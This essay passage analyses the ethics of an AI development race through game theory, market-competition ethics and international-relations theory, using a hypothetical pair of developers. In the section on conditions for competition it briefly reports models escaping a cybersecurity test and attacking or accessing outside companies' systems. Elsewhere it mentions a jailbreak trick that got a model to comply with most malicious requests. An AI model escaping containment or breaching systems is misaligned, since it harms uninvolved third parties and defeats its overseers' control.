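In an assurance game, the right choice depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. The payoffs below are Alder's, and Birch's are the same with the roles reversed. The sizes of the payoffs matter here as well as their order.

| | Birch finishes its tests | Birch rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder finishes its tests** | 4 | 0 |
| **Alder rushes** | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that Birch finishes its tests. If Alder finishes its own tests, it can expect 4p. If Alder rushes, it can expect 3p + 1(1 − p), which is 1 + 2p. Finishing is better when 4p is greater than 1 + 2p, which is when p is more than one half.

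The same calculation works for any assurance game. Let g be what Alder gains by waiting instead of rushing when Birch waits, and let l be what it loses by waiting when Birch rushes. Waiting is the better choice if p is greater than l/(l + g). Above, both g and l are 1. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's fourth version g is 2, so the threshold is one third if we treat their numbers as quantities. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, g is 8 and the threshold falls to one ninth. This is why they say that inspection needn't be perfect, because the more a race would harm both sides, the less trust each side needs.

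These thresholds are only as reliable as the payoffs they assume. A state that feared subjection as much as it valued peace might score showing restraint alone at −10 instead of 0. In Katzke and Futerman's game, it would then need to be 58 percent sure, rather than 11 percent, that its rival would also show restraint.

If Alder is in the assurance game above, "we had no choice" amounts to claiming that Birch was more likely than not to rush. Birch's release date isn't enough to show this, because Birch may have started its tests earlier. Its silence isn't enough either, particularly if Alder never asked.

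Birch is making the same calculation about Alder. If Birch learns that Alder is preparing to cut its tests, Birch has more reason to cut its own, and Alder's suspicion will then prove correct. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a similar warning about states, and they doubt that a race to AGI has begun. They take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they consider that certainty unrealistic.

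Alder's influence over Birch could make restraint the better choice even with the payoffs of version 1. Suppose Birch is 90 percent likely to hold back if it sees Alder hold back, but only 20 percent likely if it sees Alder race. Restraint is then worth 2.7 to Alder and racing 2.4. The usual argument for racing assumes that Alder's choice doesn't affect Birch's, but here it does. However, a selfish Birch with the same payoffs would do best to race once Alder had committed to holding back. Alder would therefore need some reason to believe the 90 percent figure, such as Birch wanting its cooperation next year.

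### Putting a price on catastrophe

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) derive the kind of game from a formula in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*. The paper, dated May 2026, has not been peer reviewed. Dung is one of its seven authors, and two others belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely.

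Two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and four variables determine the rest:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against a safe win, so C = 5 means that a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
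- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far a lead or a burst of speed improves the odds of winning. The larger it is, the less they help.

In the game, a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, and one that wins while pausing never does. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of control. The figure is an assumption informed by opinion, not a measured risk. The word "pause" is a little misleading, since a pausing state can still win. It is more like a developer that finishes its tests than one that abandons its model, so the game fits Alder better than the paper's subject might suggest.

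If two equally capable rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 both pause, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82 percent, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). That payoff falls to 0.5 as C rises to about 1.6. Above this level, each prefers to pause if the other does.

Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify by self-interest. The pausing state wins only 18 percent of the time and remains exposed to the rival's mistakes. Pausing is better for it than racing only if C exceeds about 8.9.

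In the general thresholds, L is a player's chance of losing if both make the same choice, s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and B = (1 − s)/σ. A player should pause alongside a pausing rival if C is at least W(1 − e^(−B))L/(1 − s) − 1. It should pause against a racing rival if C is at least sW(e^B − 1)L/(1 − s) − 1. For equal rivals with s = 0.85, the thresholds are as follows.

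| Conditions | C needed to pause together | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues name four outcomes. In Preemption, C is too low for either side to pause, and both race. In Trust, both would pause if each could rely on the other. In Safe Harmony, C is so high that both pause. In Subversion, which arises only between unequal rivals, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. For example, suppose W = 1, σ = 0.1, and the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice. When C is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader does better to pause even though the laggard races, because the leader still wins two times in three.

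If Alder and Birch are level and the first row of the table describes them, Alder's defence depends on C. At C = 1, rushing serves its interests whatever Birch does. At C = 5, rushing makes sense only if Alder has enough reason to expect Birch to rush. At C = 10, Alder should finish its tests even if it knows that Birch won't, so it can't defend rushing as self-interest.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed risk. If it is 5 percent instead of 15, the thresholds in the first row become 2.9 and 5.2. Both change because in this model a player that gives up less safety also gains less speed. The model also treats the contest as a single choice between two extremes and ends it when somebody wins, though a loser might well go on to build a dangerous system of its own.

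Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, polls, summits and new government safety institutes. These are good evidence that more people are worried, but weak evidence that any government puts C above 1.6, since a government can sign a declaration without giving up a lead. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

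### An experiment on falling behind

People don't always choose the option that is best in a payoff table. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play companies in a two-player race. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player one step. Unsafe development moved a player one and a half steps and earned more in that round, whatever the rival chose. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, and tied players shared it. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or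 90 percent, depending on the group, for a winner who had chosen unsafe development every time, and half that for one who had chosen it half the time.

The setback risk changed the kind of game people were playing. The table gives expected earnings, in the experiment's currency, for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Safe alone |
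|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent risk, unsafe play dominates, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, the payoffs form an assurance game. By the formula above, to choose safe play over unsafe as a fixed strategy, a player would need to be 68 percent sure that the rival will play safe at 60 percent risk, but only 3 percent sure at 90 percent. Real players, however, could change course. One who plays unsafe once and safe thereafter beats an always-safe rival by half a step, at little risk.

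From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent risk groups, against 64 percent in the 10 percent group. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would make people play more safely and that attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect play. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 percent group later, and its difference from the others was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation.

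They then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to answer unsafe play with unsafe play. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a player would choose it too were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. A player who otherwise had an even chance of choosing it would then do so between 65 and 70 percent of the time. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effect on the odds was smaller, at about 1.3 times, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

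The effect in the paper's title is shakier. In one model, each extra step of lead cut the odds of unsafe play by about a quarter when both players had just played safe (p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first move, the result was no longer significant. In a simpler model, the estimate pointed the other way, with players who were ahead slightly more inclined to play unsafe. I would not rest

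 a policy on it.

More basically, the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play competition caused, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group. A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, and players were risking a few pounds rather than a company or a country.

The useful finding for Alder is that one careless move seems to prompt another. This may help excuse a company that copies a reckless rival, but it also gives Alder reason to worry about how Birch would respond if Alder released early.

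### Which game Alder and Birch are in

It takes little to move Alder from one game to another, as some invented figures show. Suppose Alder would earn $30 million by releasing early while Birch waits, and lose $80 million by waiting while Birch releases early. Suppose also that releasing early carries a one percent chance of a serious accident.

If an accident would cost Alder $1 billion, the expected cost of rushing is $10 million. Alder then gains by rushing whether or not Birch waits, and if Birch's figures are the same, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If an accident would cost Alder $5 billion, the expected cost is $50 million, which is too much to pay for a head start but worth paying to avoid being left behind. They are then in an assurance game, and Alder should wait if it is more than 60 percent sure that Birch will wait. If an accident would cost $10 billion, the expected cost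 is $100 million, and Alder should wait whatever Birch does.

The accident could be equally terrible for the public in all three cases, but the share of the damage that Alder has to pay for differs. A company might truthfully say that it was in a prisoner's dilemma, but if the dilemma existed because the law let it leave its victims to pay for most of the damage, that is a poor basis for claiming that it had no choice.

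Alder will judge the payoffs by what it believes a lead is worth and how likely it thinks an accident is, and it may be wrong about both. An executive who greatly overrates the value of being first will sincerely report a prisoner's dilemma where a calmer colleague would see an assurance game. Because sincerity isn't enough, Alder should be able to show the estimates it used, and preferably that it made them before it wanted to release.

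Trust is harder to sustain with more than two developers. Suppose Alder has five rivals, each independently 90 percent likely to wait, and one early release is enough to start a race. The chance that all five wait is only 59 percent. In the game where Alder needed to be more than half sure of Birch, it would now need to be about 87 percent sure of each rival. Roussel and colleagues also expect extra players to leave less room for a pause. However, a model of a single choice between two states leaves out that companies deal with each other repeatedly, share suppliers and hire one another's staff.

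Even a correct payoff table would show only what is prudent for the players. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that their arguments also undermine the moral case for racing. That is plausible where a catastrophe would strike everyone, but it needs a further premise about what the players owe to people whose losses the table leaves out. Cooperation between players can also harm other people. Two shops that agree to keep their prices high are in a prisoner's dilemma because each would gain by undercutting the other, but their customers are better off when one of them does.

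## Whether the ethics of market competition applies

The two shops' price agreement would be illegal in most rich countries. In the United States their managers can go to prison, as Rauterberg (2016) points out in *The Corporation's Place in Society*. We usually admire rivals who make peace, but we require companies in a market to keep competing because everyone else benefits. Alder could likewise argue that although its race with Birch is unpleasant for both companies, the public gets better AI sooner, so neither does wrong by trying to win.

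### Why a baker may ruin another baker

Suppose a new bakery opens across the street from an old one, sells better bread for less, and drives it out of business. The old baker has lost as much as if someone had burned his shop down, yet hardly anyone thinks the newcomer wronged him. An ethics of competition has to explain why.

Albert Carr's *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968) treats business as a game with its own rules. Carr argues that normal business practice breaks everyday moral rules, such as the rule that one should tell the whole truth. He considers these practices legitimate because many business people accept them and a company that refused to join in would be at a serious disadvantage. Kirkpatrick (2002) notes in *A Critique of "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"* that Carr's main comparison is with poker, where nobody calls a bluffer a liar.

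If a practice were legitimate whenever most companies followed it and refusing was expensive, releasing half-tested models would become legitimate once enough developers did it. Poker is also a poor comparison, because its players choose to play and risk only their own chips, while AI developers can harm people who never agreed to the risk.

Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, is much more suspicious of people who claim that their job permits them to harm others. He pairs claims that may be true but justify little with claims that would justify a lot but are false. For example, voters may expect politicians to deceive them, but they don't consent to it. A person buying a used car may expect the dealer to lie about its defects, but that doesn't give the dealer a right to lie. People who have read about AI for years may likewise expect companies to release risky models without having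 agreed to it.

An executive at Alder might say she is only doing her duty to the investors. Applbaum answers this with two imaginary countries. In Badland, people cheat and poison one another for personal gain. In Roland, they do the same things on behalf of clients, and take pride in their loyalty. The victims are no better off in Roland. Applbaum concludes that a promise to wrong somebody has no moral force, so Alder's investors can't give its executives permission to do what the investors may not do themselves.

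A defender of competition can still argue that the system as a whole does good when each side pursues its own aims. Applbaum replies that the defender must then explain how selfish acts produce that good and show that the conditions for it hold. Even that may not be enough, because a good system doesn't automatically justify every act its rules allow.

In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2007) tries to meet this challenge for markets. He starts from the prisoner's dilemma that sellers face over prices. Suppose two bakers each bake 100 loaves a day and sell 70 at $5, taking in $350. If one cuts his price to $4, he sells all 100 and takes in $400. The other loses customers and has to match the cut. At $4 each sells perhaps 80 loaves and takes in $320, so both are worse off than before. But their customers get more bread for less money, and less of it goes stale.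 Farmers, millers and everyone else can also judge from the price how scarce bread is, which helps them decide what to produce.

Heath compares this with sport. If every runner trains harder, the same person may still win and the runners will have given up their free time without gaining anything, but spectators get a better race. Steroids put the same pressure on rivals as training does, but they damage athletes' health. For Heath, competition is healthy if the benefits to others outweigh what the competitors lose, and it needs rules to stay that way because competitors mostly want to win.

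So the new baker may ruin the old one by selling better bread, but not by burning his shop down. The old baker's loss still counts as a harm, but Heath thinks the benefits of market competition as a whole outweigh it. He therefore thinks competitors may harm each other only through the kinds of conduct that produce those benefits.

### What a company may not profit from

Heath developed this view in his book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). Economists have proved that under certain ideal conditions, known as perfect competition, markets reach a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. A market failure occurs when the absence of one of these conditions keeps a market from reaching such an outcome. Heath's rule, as Rauterberg quotes it, is that companies may seek profit only through strategies that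 "would be permissible under conditions of perfect competition".

Pollution is the standard example of a market failure. A factory that dumps its waste in a river can charge less than a cleaner rival without being more efficient, because the people downstream bear the harm. Economists call this a negative externality. Markets can also fail when sellers know something that buyers don't. Heath recounts that after Hungary privatized food production, some manufacturers improved the color of their paprika by adding ground-up paint, much of it containing lead. Honest producers came under pressure to do the same. In 1994 the government had to remove all the country's paprika from the shops.

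The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Heath's *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* lists the duties Heath derives. Among other things, companies should reduce the harm they do to outsiders, tell customers what they need to know, avoid creating barriers to new competitors, and not oppose regulation that aims to correct market imperfections. These duties apply even where no law requires them. Laws are slow and imprecise, and Heath thinks a company should respect their purpose as well as their wording.

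Heath also argues that a rival's misconduct can at most excuse a company for copying it, and never justifies doing so. A good sportswoman doesn't start playing dirty when her opponent does, even if she loses as a result. So Alder can't justify an early release by proving that Birch is careless.

### Five conditions, tested on frontier AI

The case for letting companies fight depends on several conditions, some from economics and some from the law that surrounds markets:

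- The costs fall on the people who trade or compete.
- Buyers can judge the quality of what they buy.
- Companies have to pay for the damage they do.
- Those who lose can recover.
- The same rules bind every competitor.

For much of what AI developers sell, these conditions hold well enough. A law firm can try two models on the same contracts, compare the answers and the bills, and cancel one subscription. If the model it chose turns out to be slow or bad at arithmetic, the firm suffers most of the harm and can switch next month. Alder and Birch may therefore compete as hard as they like on things like price, speed and accuracy.

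Serious accidents are different, first in whom they harm. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that in July OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had gained access to the systems of three real companies during a test in May. None of these companies was harmed by something it had bought. The developers hadn't released the models for the use that caused the harm, so no customer could have prevented it by choosing products more carefully.

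Buyers also have trouble judging safety. They can see whether a model writes good code, but they can't easily see whether it would help somebody build a biological weapon. Publishing test results would help, but less than it would have helped with lead in paprika, because better information doesn't remove an externality. A family that learns about the lead will stop buying the paprika because they would be eating it. A bank that learns of a small chance that a cheap model will help cause a pandemic still gets the whole discount and bears only a tiny share of the danger.

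Liability could solve this problem if developers had to pay for all the damage they caused, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of damage and Alder is worth $50 billion. A court could take everything Alder owns and the victims would still bear 95 percent of the loss. If the chance of the accident is one in 10,000, a test that prevents it is worth $100 million to society but only $5 million to Alder's owners. The victims would also have to prove that Alder's model, and not someone else's, made the difference. California's SB 53 adds penalties for breaking its requirements, but caps them at $1 million per violation, which is very little for a large developer.

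Whether losers can recover matters even in ordinary markets. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, imagine Ann, who grows red apples. Blue apples come into fashion, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann, who has no savings, starves. The outcome is efficient and involves no market failure. They conclude that Heath's theory permits too much, because severe harm to a competitor is a strong reason against a transaction even when the market works ideally. Heath could answer that taxes and transfers should protect people like Ann, but Endörfer and Larue reply that he would then have to show that enough of the market's gains remain after redistribution.

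Alder's investors and engineers are in a much better position than Ann. If Birch wins, most of them will find other investments and jobs, but outsiders may never recover from an accident. Alder can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo an attack that the model has already helped with. If it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't switch off the copies either. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares present models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and expects that later ones may be more like nuclear material. If he is right, recovery will become harder as the commercial rewards grow.

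Developers share some common rules, such as the law of fraud, and the EU has begun to enforce its AI Act. According to Mills, the European Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies by 1 September. But developers have no common rule for how much testing is enough. Mills also cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results alongside any release in the year to June 2026. The other five may have tested carefully in private, but their rivals can't tell, and will feel the same pressure as a runner who suspects that half the field is taking steroids.

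Even the comparison with sport has limits. In *On the Analogy Between Business and Sport*, Sinnicks (2022) objects that harms people risk voluntarily differ importantly from those they don't. A boxer has agreed to the risk of injury, but most of the people exposed to Alder's model haven't agreed to its risks.

### Whether Heath asks too much

Rauterberg accepts most of Heath's criticism of profit-seeking but doubts that companies could follow Heath's rules. If a company gives up profit to protect outsiders, its competitors will take its customers. Its share price will also fall, which lets somebody buy it cheaply, fire the managers and start exploiting the market failure again. In his example, ExxonMobil decides to charge for the damage its carbon emissions do, estimated at $85 per ton of carbon dioxide. That would add more than $35 to the price of every barrel of oil it sells, and its managers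 would soon lose their jobs.

This is a good reason to doubt that conscience can replace law, but it doesn't show that the company may pollute. It also applies only loosely to Alder. A two-month delay is a limited loss, whereas the carbon charge would apply to every barrel forever. And if Alder's founders control its voting shares, nobody can take the company over without their agreement. But the delay recurs with each new model, and a company that can absorb the loss once may not be able to absorb it five times.

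Endörfer and Larue raise a different objection, that to obey Heath fully, a factory would have to know how much pollution is best for society. That amount is probably more than zero, and only an ideal market could reveal it. If a company instead makes only deals that benefit both buyer and seller, it may still do terrible damage to others. Their simpler proposal is that companies may trade for mutual benefit but may not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, or exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm.

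This limit fits Alder's situation much better than a duty to find the perfect amount of testing. It needs some interpretation, because Alder can foresee only that its model might cause harm, not that it will. If "foreseeably" covered only harms that a company expects, the easiest way to comply would be to avoid running the tests. The limit makes sense only if it also covers serious risks that a company knows about and has chosen not to check.

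### Lobbying for and against safety laws

Heath is most critical of companies that fight corrections to a market failure. American carmakers opposed compulsory seat belts and catalytic converters, and the oil industry fought the ban on leaded gasoline. He considers this doubly wrong because the companies profited from the failure and spent money to keep it in place.

His rule tells companies not to oppose changes that aim to correct a market failure. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a bill with a good goal can still require useless paperwork. A fairer version would let a developer oppose a particular remedy if it supports another that would reduce the danger about as much and about as soon. A company that opposes every bill and supports no alternative would fail this test.

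Anthropic passes this test more easily than most developers, at least on Amodei's account. He writes that the company helped pass three transparency laws, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He had earlier worried that binding rules written too soon would create useless paperwork and miss the real dangers, but he now thinks the dangers are clear enough. Anthropic's proposal would require outside testing of models above a certain amount of computing power, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would also let the government block or reverse a release.

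Amodei is an interested party, but these rules would bind his own company, which counts in his favor. Still, the rules don't settle what Anthropic may do before they exist. A company that campaigns against a harmful practice should also stop engaging in it.

OpenAI responded to SB 53 differently. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 12 August 2025, it asked California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Accepting the EU code might have avoided some duplicated work without much loss of safety. The federal alternative was weaker because a company and an agency could agree on terms the public never sees, and SB 53 was meant to make safety practices public.

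Meta refused to sign the same EU code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Signing was voluntary and Meta remained subject to the Act, so the refusal wasn't opposition to the law itself. Kaplan may also have been right about parts of the code. Under Heath's rule, the judgment depends on whether Meta then found another way to serve the Act's purpose or did less.

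### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

Companies can also misuse a safety law by supporting it. David Sacks makes this charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's plan. According to Mills, Gomez of Cohere similarly thinks the calls to slow down look like a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let dominant companies define the rules. An analyst quoted by the Associated Press also accused the top companies of using safety to build "a wall or a moat".

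These statements don't prove much about anyone's motives, and Gomez has a commercial interest of his own. Who would write the standards is better evidence. Mills reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a standards body, which they expect to launch by the end of 2026 or early 2027, while Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. The three companies could choose tests that suit their own models and write requirements that developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, can't meet.

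The critics' case is also supported by the cost of compliance, which weighs more heavily on small companies. If an audit costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1 percent of its revenue, while a company with $100 million pays 20 percent. The large company might welcome the audit just because it hurts the smaller one.

Lawmakers can deal with much of this by exempting small developers. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's proposal is based on computing power, so it would also exempt most startups, but it would cover a newcomer that raised enough money to train a huge model before selling anything. That seems right, since the model would be just as dangerous without customers. Mills points out that scarce, expensive chips already keep most startups from building frontier models. Safety rules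 therefore exclude fewer startups than critics suggest, because a company that can afford the chips can usually afford the tests.

Heath's duties can conflict here, because the same audit may protect outsiders and make it harder for new companies to compete. In a post about large phone companies that wanted to keep Verizon out of their market, Business Ethics Blog argues that a company may put rivals out of business through innovation but may not seek limits on competition. A large developer that sincerely wants the audit could show it by offering to pay into a fund that covers smaller developers' costs. If it insists on a version that only it can pass, the critics are probably right about its motives.

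The charge is much stronger against a private standards club than against a public law with an exemption for small companies. A company can also support a good rule for selfish reasons. A carmaker with the best seat belts might lobby to make them mandatory in order to hurt its rivals, but the rule would still save lives.

### What competition protects

A world with one AI developer might have no race, but it would have other dangers. Amodei warns that powerful AI in the wrong hands could be the ultimate tool of autocracy, and that someone could seize power with it before existing legal protections had time to work. A company without rivals could also set its own terms for hospitals, newspapers and governments. Competition makes such dominance harder. It also lets regulators block one company's unsafe model without cutting everyone off from AI.

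Rivalry can also make products safer. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can move to a competitor, which gives the company a reason to fix the fault. Researchers at one company also have a strong incentive to find weaknesses in another's model. This pressure works best on faults that customers notice and suffer from themselves, and less well on rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people.

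More developers also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If ten developers each had an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 18 percent. A monopolist would have to be about nine times as dangerous as any one of them to create the same risk. A company that answers to nobody could be that dangerous, so we can't tell from the number of developers alone whether monopoly or competition is safer.

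We can keep competition while limiting what companies compete on. Airlines compete on fares, routes and legroom, while a regulator decides when they must inspect their engines. Passengers get cheaper flights, and no airline can gain an advantage by skipping an inspection. AI developers could compete in the same way on price, speed and usefulness. Gomez's fear of dominant companies is a reason to care about who sets the testing rules, but it hardly justifies letting each company decide whether to finish its tests.

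### How hard Alder may compete

Alder may do a great deal to beat Birch. It can hire Birch's engineers, guard its own secrets, cut its prices, and advertise truthfully that its model is better. If Birch goes bankrupt as a result, Alder has done nothing wrong. Alder can also sell its older, tested model at a lower price for four months to keep its customers from leaving.

Some of the remaining tests may concern only ordinary quality, such as how often the model makes mistakes in a spreadsheet. Alder could skip those if it told its customers, because they would be the ones affected and could decide whether the discount was worth it. It can't skip tests for dangerous capabilities on the same grounds, because a customer can't consent on behalf of a hospital that somebody attacks using the customer's account. If Alder released in two months with those tests unfinished, it would gain its head start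 partly by putting other people at risk, as the factory gains by dumping its waste in the river.

Alder and Birch may make the conditional promise to finish their safety tests, even though an agreement between rivals to stop competing over speed can look suspicious. Heath wants bakers to compete on price because their customers gain from it, but outsiders don't gain when the two companies compete over who can skip more safety tests. The agreement is acceptable only if the companies don't also fix their prices or shut out a newcomer that is willing to do the same tests.

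## Whether the ethics of rivalry between states applies

An agreement between Alder and Birch is easier to trust if one court can hold both companies to it. Suppose that Alder is American and Birch is Chinese. No common authority could then punish Birch for cutting its tests short, and Alder could say that its lead protects its country as well as its profits. Many people who want strict limits on what companies do to each other accept much looser limits for states, so Alder may have a better case for an early release than it had when the rivalry was only commercial.

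### What realists claim

Realists are writers on international politics who think that the lack of a world government explains much of what states do. A government that fears an invasion has no police to call, as a citizen who fears a burglar does. It has only its own strength and its allies, and it can never be sure what its neighbours intend. If it holds back while a rival arms, it may end up having to obey the rival.

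Some realists conclude that morality doesn't apply between states at all. Hans Morgenthau was more careful. In the second edition of *Politics Among Nations* (1954), he argued that a person may sacrifice herself for a principle, but a government has no right to sacrifice the people in its care. For example, a pacifist may let a robber take her savings, but a finance minister may not let a foreign power take everyone's savings, because the money isn't his to give away.

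A government acts for other people, which is a good reason for it to be warier than a private person. But acting for people doesn't create rights that they lack. A guardian may put his ward's interests ahead of the neighbours', but he may not poison their well to raise the value of the ward's land. Realism also gives every government the same permission, so if Washington may race because Beijing might dominate it, Beijing may race for the same reason.

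### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how two states that only want to be safe can frighten each other into an arms race:

1. One state feels unsafe and arms itself, purely for defence.
2. Its neighbour can see the weapons but not the intention, and most weapons that can defend can also attack.
3. The neighbour arms as well, to restore its own safety.
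4. The state that armed first knows that its own weapons were harmless, so it takes the neighbour's as a sign of hostility and arms further.

Both have now spent more and are less safe than before, though neither wanted to attack anyone.

Something similar may have happened in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, notes that it found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organizations access so that they could repair their systems. But a flaw has to be found before anyone can repair or exploit it, and China didn't have the model. Ferguson considers Beijing's insecurity rational. He fears that Xi Jinping might move against Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, before China falls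 further behind. China might be able to do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to resist.

Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Mythos shows how hard it is to tell them apart in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that governments can't count AI as they count planes or missiles. Whether AI favours attack is less clear. Ferguson thinks it does for now, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to repair them all. But Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

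The dilemma weakens the realist case even on realist assumptions. A government that puts its people's safety first has to consider the fear its actions cause, and sometimes its safest move is to reassure a rival. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it had nothing to gain from a Soviet accident. An American developer that found a reliable way to keep its models under control would have a similar reason to share it with Birch.

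### Beitz's four conditions

In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), the philosopher Charles Beitz asked what would have to be true for Hobbes's comparison of kings with gladiators to hold. He gave four conditions:

- States are the actors that matter.
- They have roughly equal power, so that even the weakest can threaten the strongest.
- Each can run its internal affairs independently of the others.
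- Without a superior power to enforce common rules, nobody can reliably expect others to keep them.

Beitz argued that international relations in his own day met none of these conditions. AI meets some of them a little better.

Companies build the most capable AI models, though states matter a great deal because they control exports, electricity and armies. Some of the fiercest rivalries are between companies in the same country. Alder, for example, may lose far more customers to another American developer than to Birch. A company's claim to a state's liberties is also hard to justify, because the company already has a government above it.

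Hobbes let people strike first because anyone could kill them. The United States and China come close to that equality of power because they can destroy each other with nuclear weapons, but most other countries don't. The two could be much less equal in AI. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export rules. A country with that large a lead has a weaker claim to Hobbes's permission than the country trying to catch up. Companies are further from the situation Hobbes described, since they can bankrupt each other but not conquer each other.

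AI developers depend heavily on others. American companies design most of the best chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, Taiwan manufactures them, and China dominates the supply of some metals the industry needs, such as gallium and germanium. This gives the United States and China ways to hurt each other, but also something to offer in a negotiation. Companies also depend on one another. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, points out that the American startup Perplexity offers its subscribers a Chinese model.

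The comparison with gladiators is strongest on the remaining point, expectations of compliance. Beitz observed that states keep many rules without a world police force because each wants the others to keep them too. But the United States and China have no common rule on testing frontier models, and neither could easily check whether the other followed one. Two American companies at least share courts and a legislature, but if Birch is Chinese, Alder has very little basis for trusting it.

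Alder may therefore decline to make concessions that are useful only if Birch makes them too. This is much narrower than the full liberty Hobbes describes, and a company inside a working state can't claim even this narrower permission against its own public.

### The case for a democratic lead

The most popular argument for staying ahead of China is that democracies should lead because the kind of government that has the strongest AI matters to everyone, including people in China. This is not a realist argument, because realism provides no basis for judging which country deserves to win.

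Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this argument at length. Authoritarian governments have always depended on many people to carry out surveillance, censorship and arrests, and Anthropic warns that powerful AI "may remove that dependency". It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data for repression. It also expects that a military could deploy new AI capabilities within weeks. In November 2026, Amodei rejected a complete pause partly for this reason, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

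Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. It cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Concordia AI's more recent count of 5 of 10 suggests some improvement, though the two lists may not cover the same companies. Anthropic adds that a close race would push developers on both sides to release faster, and thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

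The danger to political freedom is real. Dictatorships have sometimes fallen because soldiers refused to shoot, and a machine might fire when ordered. If the only choice were between an American lead in AI and a Chinese one, many people who distrust the American government would still choose the American one.

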